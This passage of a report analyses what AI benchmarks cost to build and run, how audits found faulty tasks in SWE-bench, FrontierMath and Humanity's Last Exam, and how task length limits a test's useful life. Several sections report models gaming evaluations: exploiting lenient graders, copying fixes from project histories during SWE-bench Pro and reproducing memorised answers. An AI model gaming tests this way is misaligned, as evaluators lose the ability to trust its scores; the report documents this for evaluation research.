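If these averages are for single attempts, SemiAnalysis's three attempts cost about $32,000 for Opus 5.5. Testing four models at that price would cost more than GPQA reportedly cost to build. SemiAnalysis tested 20 models at launch, though most were much cheaper to run, and plans to update its benchmark every three to six months.

Indices that combine several benchmarks cost less per task but contain many more tasks. Artificial Analysis reports that the average cost per task for the ten leading models on its October 2026 index ranges from $0.96 for GPT-6.1 Terra to $13.04 for Claude Fable 5.1. Four of the index's nine benchmarks alone require a total of 1,644 attempts, based on the task counts and repeats in Artificial Analysis' methodology. At the average prices, those attempts would cost about $1,600 for Terra and $21,000 for Fable. These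 figures are rough because a long coding task costs far more than a question about a document.

Running a model with less computing saves money but changes what the test measures. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its index at the lowest effort setting, which cost $0.98 per task, and 58 at the highest, which cost $10.04. The cheap run can still help buyers choose a model, but it is a poor basis for an upper bound on what the model can do, because spending ten times as much makes it considerably more capable.

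Running an evaluation also takes calendar time. METR runs each model on every task six times, for about 1,000 attempts per model. In theory this takes a day, but METR says the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, because the software running the tasks breaks, some tasks need repairs, and several people have to check attempts that may have exploited the grader. METR therefore skips some models. In August 2026, its list of recent models without a published horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

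### Who can still afford it

University groups and other small teams are the most likely to be priced out. In 2025, a group led by researchers at Princeton University ran the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tested nine models on nine benchmarks. The group made 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, or less than $2 each. At GDPx prices, the same budget would pay for about 780 attempts with Opus 5.5. That is enough to test one model on one benchmark with three attempts per task, with little left for a second harness.

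Small teams also face this cost when they build tests, because they must try draft tasks on models. If an agent benchmark needed 28 attempts per finished task, as Humanity's Last Exam did per public question, testing the drafts on Opus 5.5 alone would add over $1,400 to the cost of each task at GDPx prices. For 206 tasks, that is almost $300,000, not including experts' pay. A team could screen drafts with a cheaper model first, but it would still need the expensive one to check the tasks that remain.

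AI companies have an advantage in both respects, because they can run their own models at cost rather than the public price and they already buy similar tasks for training. Outside testers can ask them for free access, as long as the companies don't get to choose which results are published. Free access would help a university group with the computing bill for GDPx. It would help much less with GDPval when humans do the grading, since the $19,000 for one model goes to professionals' time, or with METR's work, since METR has money but can't find enough people.

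## What audits find after release

The cost figures so far count every question or task that builders released, but many of those turned out to be faulty. Lee puts the share of MMLU questions with errors at about 6.5%. Auditors have found higher rates in the harder benchmarks that followed, from about a sixth of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified to 42% of the problems in FrontierMath. These errors can make a benchmark seem to last longer than it does, and they make its cost per usable question look too low.

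### What wrong answer keys do to a score

If the answer key for a 1,000-question benchmark has 100 wrong answers, a model can get credit only on the other 900 questions, unless it happens to give the same wrong answer as the key.

| Questions the model truly answers correctly | Measured score | Correct answers marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 5 |
| 50% | 45% | 50 |
| 95% | 85.5% | 95 |
| 100% | 90% | 100 |

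A perfect model scores 90%, so anyone who assumes the ceiling is 100% would think the benchmark still had 10 points of headroom after models had saturated it. The ranking is affected much less, since the gap between the two strongest models in the table shrinks only from 5 points to 4.5.

For agent tasks, a test that rejects correct work has the same effect as a wrong answer key. This is a particular problem for anyone using the score as an upper bound, because it makes the model look less capable than it is. Other faults inflate scores. A comment on the LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes a 2025 paper by Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues, who found that τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successes, and that SWE-Lancer, a coding test, let agents score 100% without solving anything. They also found that scores on one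 part of OSWorld, a test of computer use, were 28% too low because websites had changed since its release.

A score higher than a model would get by answering every question correctly is a warning sign. If a model gets 94% on the benchmark in the example, it has matched at least 40 wrong answers in the answer key. It might have exploited the grader or seen the key in training.

### SWE-bench Verified

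OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

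In 49 of these tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One description asks for a program to read Python type hints when it draws diagrams, but the tests import a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't ask for. For example, one programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

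The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and that is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. o3 solved those consistently, so their tests can be passed, but some may be too lenient. OpenAI's own models compete on this benchmark, so it has more reason to look for tests that reject correct solutions than for tests that accept wrong ones.

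If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, the highest score a model could legitimately reach would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. But two months later Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, so the model must have passed at least 51 of the faulty tasks. A strong model can sometimes guess a function name from a project's conventions, but it may also remember it from training.

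OpenAI found evidence of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model recalled in its reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced specific details of some human-written fixes, and Gemini did so from a task's ID alone.

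GPT-5 had access to the solutions while it questioned the models, so its questions could have revealed the answers. OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases, then reviewed the published examples by hand. The examples make it very likely that all three models had seen some of the tasks. They don't show how much contamination raised each model's score, because OpenAI didn't estimate how many tasks each model had memorized.

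### SWE-bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, less than five months after making it. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents with access to the code investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

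This audit also looked for tests that accept incomplete fixes. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers named this as the most common fault, and the agents did so for 4.1%. Lenient tests help explain how the best score could reach 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points of that score came from them.

OpenAI's estimate has some independent support. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of the full set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. That range doesn't count lenient tests, so it is compatible with a total near 30%.

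Models could also look up the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Keeping the tasks out of training data doesn't prevent this.

A study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts, according to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog and only a second-hand source. When Cursor blocked access to the project history and restricted the internet, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the model still solved every task it had solved without looking up the answer, it also solved about three-quarters of the tasks where it had looked. The 63% figure therefore greatly overstates how much of the score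 depended on retrieval.

### FrontierMath

*Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports Epoch AI's original estimate that 7% of FrontierMath's problems had a fatal ambiguity or a faulty answer or checking script. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. After people reviewed the problems, Epoch AI released a version on 12 June that corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed 12, for a total of 147, or 42%.

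Some of the 147 errors may have been minor, so it is fairer to compare the original 7% estimate with the share of problems that had apparently fatal errors. That share was one-third, still almost five times the estimate. Epoch was auditing its own product, so it had little reason to exaggerate. It found errors in 38% of Tier 4 problems, compared with 43% of the easier problems in Tiers 1 to 3.

Backlist, a site that collects AI news, reports in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* that scores rose across the board and rankings stayed broadly similar, as expected from the example with wrong keys. People who had used FrontierMath to compare models were mostly right about the order, but those who had used it to judge how much mathematics AI could do had underestimated the models.

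The evidence on whether OpenAI's access to FrontierMath helped its models is inconclusive. On Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Only 53 solutions were withheld, so the margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 15 points. On Tier 4, by contrast, the model did better on the problems OpenAI couldn't see. Models can also find part of a solution in old research. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one new Tier 4 problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint that offered a shortcut.

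### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam had its first repairs within three months of its release. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, the organisers ran a public bug bounty until 21 March 2025 and removed correctly reported errors. They also removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web, and replaced some deleted questions from a reserve. The final 2,500 questions came out on 3 April, and models' scores hardly changed.

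FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed further errors in Humanity's Last Exam when it tested its agents on the questions. It then used human reviewers and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions against published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading. The exam's makers then ran their own check and found an error rate of 18%, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*.

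*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, is the most thorough audit. Outside experts judged every question, answer and explanation, several models tried each question eight times, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked fixable, two independent teams proposed corrections and Alibaba's experts settled on a final version, revising 1,143 questions in all. They could not reach a confident verdict on the remaining 689.

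Many revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect the score, so 73% is not the share of the exam that is faulty. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision. Scores rose by roughly 8 to 11 points overall and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. Dividing the first gain by the second suggests that these questions make up about 26% of the text-only exam, which falls between the other two estimates.

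The seven models with published results kept the same order after the revision. However, GPT-5.2 scored 52% on the repaired questions and about 40% on the rest (derived). One explanation is that wrong answer keys let easy questions through the original filter. Another is that Zhai and colleagues used models in the audit, which may have favoured questions and answers that suit models. Alibaba also competes on this exam, but its Qwen3-Max gained no more than its rivals.

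Some corrections are debatable. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. One question is how often the second model accepts the draft if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100%, because graphics chips introduce small numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to 100%, which is correct in theory, but an engineer could reasonably defend the original.

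Artificial Analysis gave no error rate when it replaced the exam with HLE-Diamond, the makers' refined set of 1,000 questions, in October 2026, so the leader's score of 68% can't be compared with a known ceiling. With fewer questions, two models scoring in the mid-60s also have to differ by about 4.2 points for the gap to be statistically significant, compared with 2.6 points on 2,500 questions. Claude Opus 5.5's four-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is right at that limit.

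### Why faults surface late

Faults are hard to notice while models are weak. In the example with 100 wrong keys, the model that can answer 5% of the questions has 955 failures, only five of which are correct answers marked wrong. The model that can answer 95% has 145 failures, and 95 of those are correct answers marked wrong. Anyone who inspects the strong model's failures will quickly find the bad keys. This is why OpenAI found such a high share of faults among tasks that o3 often failed.

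Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that testing GPT-5.2 exposed two faulty problems. GPT-5.2 Pro should have received credit for both, which is worth about four percentage points on a set of 48. Models' confidence can also help reveal faulty questions. Zhai and colleagues compared models' stated confidence with how often the answer key marked them right. On the questions they repaired, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between the two, fell from 63 to 28 because its confident answers had often been correct.

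Strong models also make benchmarks cheaper to inspect. OpenAI notes that these models can now examine instructions, tests and failed attempts at a scale that used to be impractical. But they can't replace the specialists who settle disputed cases. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can check answers objectively. Most of the questions they examined for repair in engineering and the humanities remained uncertain.

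The best evidence that a hard benchmark is sound may come only after models saturate it. Astra matched 40 of the 41 private answers in the corrected Tier 4. A model is very unlikely to match a long exact number by chance, so this is good evidence that the corrected keys are right, although AI had also helped check them. By then, the problems were no longer hard enough to distinguish the best models.

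### Counting repair in the cost and lead time

The table gives the share of each whole benchmark with known or estimated faults. The figure for Humanity's Last Exam covers its text-only questions.

| Benchmark | Release | Audit or repair | Months after release | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | Feb 2026 | 18 | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Sep 2025 | Jul 2026 | 10 | About 30% |
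| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Nov 2024 | Jun 2026 | 19 | 43% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Jul 2025 | Jun 2026 | 11 | 38% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Jan 2025 | Feb 2026 | 13 | About 26% |

Epoch released the corrected Tier 4 problems 11 months into the benchmark's 14-month useful life, and Astra passed 90% less than three months later. Whether those 11 months count as lead time depends on the test's purpose. Epoch could rank models on the flawed version from the start, but it could not reliably measure how many problems they could solve until June 2026.

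None of the auditors published a budget, but the number of reviews gives a rough idea of the cost. OpenAI's engineers did at least 828 reviews for Verified and 1,430 for Pro. If each review took half an hour at $75 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for building Verified, the reviews cost about $31,000 and $54,000, excluding computing for the AI agents, the researchers' time and the rechecking of disputed cases. Mathematics is more expensive to check, since a single eight-hour review of each of the 350 FrontierMath problems would take 2,800 hours of specialists' time.

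Faulty questions also raise the cost of each sound one. If 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are faulty, its prize money comes to $270 per sound question instead of $200.

Builders could do more of this checking before release, but that would delay the release. Checking afterward gets the test into use sooner and lets outsiders and stronger models find the faults, but it means publishing scores that later need correction. Epoch took a month to produce the corrected set after announcing the AI flags, even though it already knew the mathematicians and owned the problems.

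## How hard a new test must be to outlast its own construction

If a test takes six months to build and has to stay useful for a year after that, it must be hard enough to challenge the models that exist a year and a half after work on it begins. The calculation below estimates how long the tasks would have to be. It is original to this report but uses published figures.

Suppose that the best models' 50% time horizon is H₀ hours when work on the test begins, and that it doubles every d months. If the lead time is L months and the useful life is U months, the tasks have to take skilled people

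T = H₀ × 2^((L + U)/d) hours.

The exponent is the number of doublings between the start of the project and the end of the test's useful life. Here, that life ends when the best models solve half the tasks, rather than 90% as in the score histories, because the calculation is for tests that provide an upper bound.

### Three published doubling times

The answer depends heavily on d, and estimates from METR's data range from about three to seven months. Kwa and colleagues estimated 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240) from models released between 2019 and early 2025. With its expanded suite, METR estimated 131 days (107 to 161) for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, but gave no interval for the second figure.

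All three figures measure the same thing over different periods. The seven-month figure goes back to GPT-2, whose time horizon was two seconds, so it covers the longest period but may be out of date. The three-month figure is the most recent and is based on the fewest models. The figures also depend on the choice of tasks, since the original suite gives 165 and 109 days for the two later periods.

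These figures could also be distorted because tasks that take humans longer are not always harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was about 3.5 minutes in 2023, so part of the fast growth since then came from passing through this easier range.

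But growth has been about as fast beyond it. METR's time horizon estimates rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, a doubling time of 3.7 months (derived). METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If the correction lowered only Opus 4.5's horizon, and by the full 20%, the doubling time would be 4.3 months. Four months is a reasonable central value.

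For H₀, the calculation uses 16 hours, METR's minimum estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026.

### What the baselines would cost

One METR researcher estimates that if 50 new 32-hour tasks were added to a suite like METR's, two human baselines for each would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and cost over $1 million, or about $310 an hour. But if models have a 16-hour horizon when construction starts, that horizon doubles every four months, and the test takes six months to build, models will solve half the new tasks two months before release.

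The table shows what the same 50 tasks would need for a lead time of 6 months and a useful life of 12.

| Doubling time | Task length | Working months per baseline | Hours for 100 baselines | Cost at $310 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1,024 hours | 6.4 | 102,400 | $32 million |
| 4 months | 362 hours | 2.3 | 36,200 | $11 million |
| 7 months | 95 hours | 0.6 | 9,500 | $3 million |

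The hourly rate matters less than the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues use $143.61 an hour as the salary of a mid-level Google engineer, and at that rate the 362-hour baselines would still cost $5.2 million. Accounting for failed attempts would instead raise the estimate. In the original study, 286 of the 558 attempts at METR's longer-form tasks succeeded. If half of the attempts at 362-hour tasks failed after as much work as the successful ones, the total would be $22 million.

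Nobody has shown that baselines of this length are practical. METR's suite has no task over 30 hours, and METR generally paid its contractors for up to 8 hours per task. Kwa and colleagues warn that it can be impractical to build a set of difficult tasks with long human baselines, partly because realistic tasks of that kind often need human graders.

### The limit that money cannot remove

In the three-month row, a single baseline takes longer than the whole lead time. Hiring more people doesn't shorten it. At 160 working hours a month, one baseline takes T/160 months, so

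L = L₀ + T/160,

where L₀ is all the other preparation. Longer tasks take models longer to reach, but they also delay the release. Combining the two equations gives the time left for everything except the baselines:

L₀ + U = d × log₂(T/H₀) − T/160.

With a 16-hour horizon and a four-month doubling time, it comes out as follows.

| Task length | Months until models solve half | Months to do the baselines | Months left for other preparation and use |
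|---|---|---|---|
| 64 hours | 8.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| 256 hours | 16.0 | 1.6 | 14.4 |
| 923 hours | 23.4 | 5.8 | 17.6 |
| 2,048 hours | 28.0 | 12.8 | 15.2 |

Each doubling of task length gains four months, no matter how long the tasks already are, while the extra baseline time keeps growing. One more hour of task length gains d/(T ln 2) months and costs 1/160 of a month. The two are equal at T = 160d/ln 2, which is 923 hours when d is 4. Tasks longer than that leave less time, not more. Putting this length back into the equation gives the most time a builder can have:

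L₀ + U ≤ d × [log₂(160d / (H₀ ln 2)) − 1/ln 2].

| Time horizon at the start | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 12.0 months | 17.6 months | 36.5 months |
| 64 hours | 6.0 months | 9.6 months | 22.5 months |
| 256 hours | None | 1.6 months | 8.5 months |

A builder who wants a year of use from a test that takes six months to build, not counting the baselines, needs 18 months plus the time for baselines. That is just over the limit for a 16-hour horizon that doubles every four months. If the project starts when the horizon is 64 hours, the test can be used for at most 3.6 months. If it starts at 256 hours, models will be solving half the tasks before the test is ready. Even at the limit, 100 baselines of 923 hours each would cost about $29 million, and the builder would have to find people who could each spare almost six months.

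At this pace, the horizon takes eight months to go from 16 to 64 hours, and the limit falls by eight months over the same period. The available time shrinks by one month per month for any value of d, so there is a fixed date after which no test of this kind can be useful. If the horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026, that date is around spring 2028 for a four-month doubling time and early 2030 for a seven-month one. A project that started in late November 2026 would have about ten months.

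An error in H₀ changes the date but not the rate at which the time runs out. ErnestScribbler calculated a factor of 2.3 for a systematic error in the human task times. With a four-month doubling time, that moves the 17.6-month limit to somewhere between 13 and 22 months. The choice of tasks also affects H₀. When METR excluded the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had done so well on the public RE-Bench tasks. A horizon 40% lower would add about three months to the limit. But the true limit may be shorter, because 16 hours was only a minimum for Mythos Preview.

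### If the doubling time changes

The calculation assumes steady exponential growth, but there are signs that growth is speeding up. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central forecast was that AI would reach a horizon of 167 hours, one working month, in mid-2029. Starting from 16 hours in spring 2026, AI would reach that horizon by spring 2028 even if the doubling time were seven months.

AI systems that help with AI research could shorten the doubling time further. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and Rodriguez summarises its report in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*. METR's best guess is that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If this cut the doubling time from four months to two, the limit for a 16-hour horizon would drop from 17.6 months to 6.8. But the estimate covers only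 one company and tasks that are easy to measure, and outsiders cannot check most of the internal evidence.

If the doubling time keeps shrinking, builders lose more than one month for each month they spend building, and the dates above are too late. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do everything human experts can do, at the required success rate, would have an infinite time horizon, so no task would be long enough, whatever the budget. If growth slows, perhaps because computing power becomes harder to expand, builders get more time than the formula allows.

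At any steady rate of growth, fast or slow, making tasks longer still stops helping at some point.

### Tests of other kinds of work

METR's suite consists mostly of software work. In other domains, METR found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon is one hour and doubles every seven months, the formula gives a limit of more than five years.

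The doubling time may also be longer outside software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. In METR's November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

Results on METR's own tasks are more mixed. Kwa and colleagues counted how many of 16 "messy" features each task had, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, each extra feature lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. But models improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, which suggests that messy work has a lower H₀ rather than a longer d. However, no task had more than 8 of the features, and writing a good research paper would have at least 9.

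OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate on real research work rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to the midpoints of the two ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and just over two hours in October (derived). The doubling time is then about five months, close to METR's, but the horizon is far shorter than on METR's tasks. With these values, the limit would be just over three years.

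Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He emphasises that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's chart would predict. The published success rates are consistent with this. Extending the same curves to 80% success gives horizons of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, although this is far outside the measured range. The success rates could also understate progress if researchers gave the agents harder work as they improved.

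Naam's objection therefore matters a lot for the dates and for anyone who wants to test reliable performance at real work. It doesn't help a builder whose test must consist of self-contained software tasks, because models have improved that quickly on those.

### If half the tasks is the wrong cut-off

A test can still rank models after the best one solves half its tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than at 50%, but double at nearly the same rate (every 204 days, compared with 207 at 50%). The best model's score would therefore take another 2 to 2.6 doublings to rise from 50% to 80%, or 8 to 10 months if the doubling time d is 4 months.

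The difference is larger with the 90% threshold from the score histories. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon on METR's curve is about a thirteenth of the 50% horizon. Tasks of about 28 hours, instead of 362, would then be enough for a six-month lead time and a year of use. The million-dollar set of 32-hour tasks, which seemed unusable as an upper bound, would work for ranking models.

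A developer who needs to rule out even occasional success, such as a model completing a dangerous task one time in five, would have to stop relying on the test 8 to 10 months before the best model solved half of it. That removes roughly half of the 17.6 months.

These conversions are less certain than the doubling time because they depend on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the whole curve, which shows how easily the slope can change. If the slope stays the same, the time available for any chosen success rate still shrinks by one month per month.

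### If nobody has to time the whole task alone

The 160-hour month is based on one person doing each baseline. A team of k people who finished in 1/k of the time would raise the limit by d × log₂k months, or eight months for a team of four when d is 4. Most teams would save less time than that, because METR counts a task as long only if people can't trivially split it into independent pieces. It would treat 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A project that a team can divide easily is a poor test of long work, since a group of AI agents could divide it easily too.

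People who already know a project could also do the work faster. On issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Models' success rates matched what Kwa and colleagues would expect from the contractors' times, so a builder who timed insiders would have to convert their times to outsiders' times. If insiders were five times as fast, the conversion would add about nine months to the limit. However, the gap between 5 and 18 equals more than seven months of progress, and the range comes from a handful of issues that took maintainers 5 to 20 minutes.

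AI assistance would also shorten human baseline times. METR discarded HCAST attempts in which people used forbidden AI tools, but allowed them on RE-Bench. When people use AI tools, their times depend on which tools were available that year, so times from different years aren't directly comparable.

Estimating task times instead of measuring them removes most of the cost in the table. METR found that 80% of its estimates were within about a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single person's attempt. Under METR's error model, about 180 tasks with estimated times would measure average task length as precisely as 50 tasks with two baselines each (derived). This works only if the errors are independent. If experts misjudge all month-long projects in the same direction, adding tasks won't correct the error, and a fourfold error amounts to eight months when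 d is 4. METR could check its estimates only on tasks that somebody had finished, none of them longer than 30 hours.

Estimating how long a task takes also doesn't show that it can be done. Kwa and colleagues had a person complete every task in their original suite at least once, including those without a formal baseline, to confirm that the instructions were sufficient. For a 923-hour task, that check takes one person nearly six months, as long as a baseline would. Skipping timed baselines therefore doesn't remove the sequential limit, unless the task comes from work that somebody has already finished or the builder can prove in some other way that a solution exists.

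## Ways to make hard tests with less human work

Builders can avoid some of these costs by using existing work. A finished program shows that the task of writing it is possible, and past failures to solve a mathematical problem suggest that it is hard. Some contests have their own judges, and AI can do part of the writing. All of these approaches still require some human work, and several make it harder to compare scores over time.

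### Rebuilding existing software

In MirrorCode, a benchmark Adamczewski built at Epoch AI with METR's support, a model gets a program's documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not open. The model has to write a new version that prints exactly the same output. Epoch keeps about a third of the tests hidden, so a model can't pass by storing a table of the right answers.

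The builder makes a task harder by picking a bigger program. Adamczewski said on Epoch AI's podcast that the format could work for anything from 10-line utilities to projects like the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. The largest programs he had prepared by then had around 100,000 lines.

The original program replaces much of the work people do for other benchmarks. It shows that the task is possible, so nobody has to spend weeks completing it first. It also produces the correct output for any input, so a language model can help write tests without having to supply the answers. People still have to choose suitable programs and build a secure environment for running them. Adamczewski did most of the engineering himself and thinks a team of three would have been much faster.

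Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, though nobody has timed one. The rebuilt version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. MirrorCode counts a task as solved only if every test passes, so the attempt counts as a failure, although the one error was in a rarely used command.

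Epoch's estimate comes to 80 to 680 hours, at 40 hours a week. Opus 4.7's predecessor had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, so rebuilding a program must be much easier for models than the time a person would need suggests. Adamczewski thinks this is because the model knows exactly what the program has to do and can keep checking its progress. A benchmark builder therefore can't simply look for a program that would take a person the 362 hours calculated earlier.

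Adamczewski had expected MirrorCode to be very hard, and he didn't say how many of its early tasks models mastered before release. When it came out, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. If a benchmark is too easy once a model solves half its tasks, MirrorCode was too easy at release, although it could still rank models.

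Epoch can make its benchmark harder by adding bigger programs, which takes less human work than writing new tasks but much more computing. One attempt at a large program took 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch's leaderboard uses 15 programs, each in two programming languages with three attempts, so every model makes 90 attempts. If every attempt cost as much as one at gotree, the total would be about $23,000 per model, and the largest programs cost far more. Epoch now stops each attempt after seven days, which keeps the leaderboard current but may cut off some attempts that would have succeeded.

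The 25 programs are open source, so models have probably seen some of the original code in training. Epoch checked for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they apparently had memorised. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain most of the results, but it may have raised some scores.

### Unsolved problems with a checking program

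Writers of ordinary FrontierMath problems have to know the answers. If a benchmark uses unsolved problems, nobody has to write solutions, but the builder needs some way to recognise a correct one.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which introduced a pilot set of 14 problems, reduces human work by asking for mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. One example is a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular set of symmetries. A computer can quickly check whether a polynomial has those symmetries, but no known method could find one. Contributors guessed that the best-placed mathematician would need from a week to ten years of full-time work for an even chance of solving a problem, and warned that these guesses might be no better than noise.

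Each problem needs its own checking program, called a verifier, and the main cost is paying mathematicians to write the problems and verifiers. Epoch AI took more than five months to expand the pilot to 50 problems. According to its change log, it removed two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers could not reliably recognise a correct solution, and a third because it wasn't important enough. It removed another in September after losing confidence that there was a solution small enough for the verifier.

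Some of the remaining problems may be unsolvable. A verifier can confirm that an object has the right properties but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that the share of unsolvable problems is very likely at least 10% and probably less than 40%. The highest possible score is therefore unknown, and a model that stopped at 70% might have solved every solvable problem.

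Epoch doesn't publish percentage scores for these problems because each one can be used only once. When somebody solves a problem, the solution gets published and later models can copy it, so Epoch retires the problem. The benchmark can show that AI has solved a problem of a certain importance, but not whether the next model is better than the one that solved it.

It can also be unclear whether AI or people solved a problem. A team found the degree-23 polynomial in August 2026 with help from AI, and one member said it would probably be impossible to clearly separate the AI's contribution from the people's. Epoch first recorded this as a human solution, then in September introduced a separate label for problems that people solved with essential help from AI.

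### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős allows a much wider range of problems because the model submits a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The problems come from Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who posed many hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing them, chose the 68 he thought hardest and most interesting from the 652 still open in August 2026. The model may prove or disprove each statement, so a false conjecture is still a usable task.

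FrontierMath Erdős took relatively little new human work. An open library maintained by Google DeepMind already had 50 of the statements in Lean. Epoch AI had AI translate the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave the first results on 1 September, weeks after Bloom selected the problems. However, the benchmark also relies on years of unpaid cataloguing and translation.

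In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and the other four models solved none. Astra also disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1931, but this cost $405, so it didn't count.

A lead of two solved problems to none out of 68 is not statistically significant, but repeated attempts suggest that Astra wasn't just lucky. It solved one of the two problems in all six finished attempts and the other in all four. With bigger budgets and other settings, it solved five problems in total. All these attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

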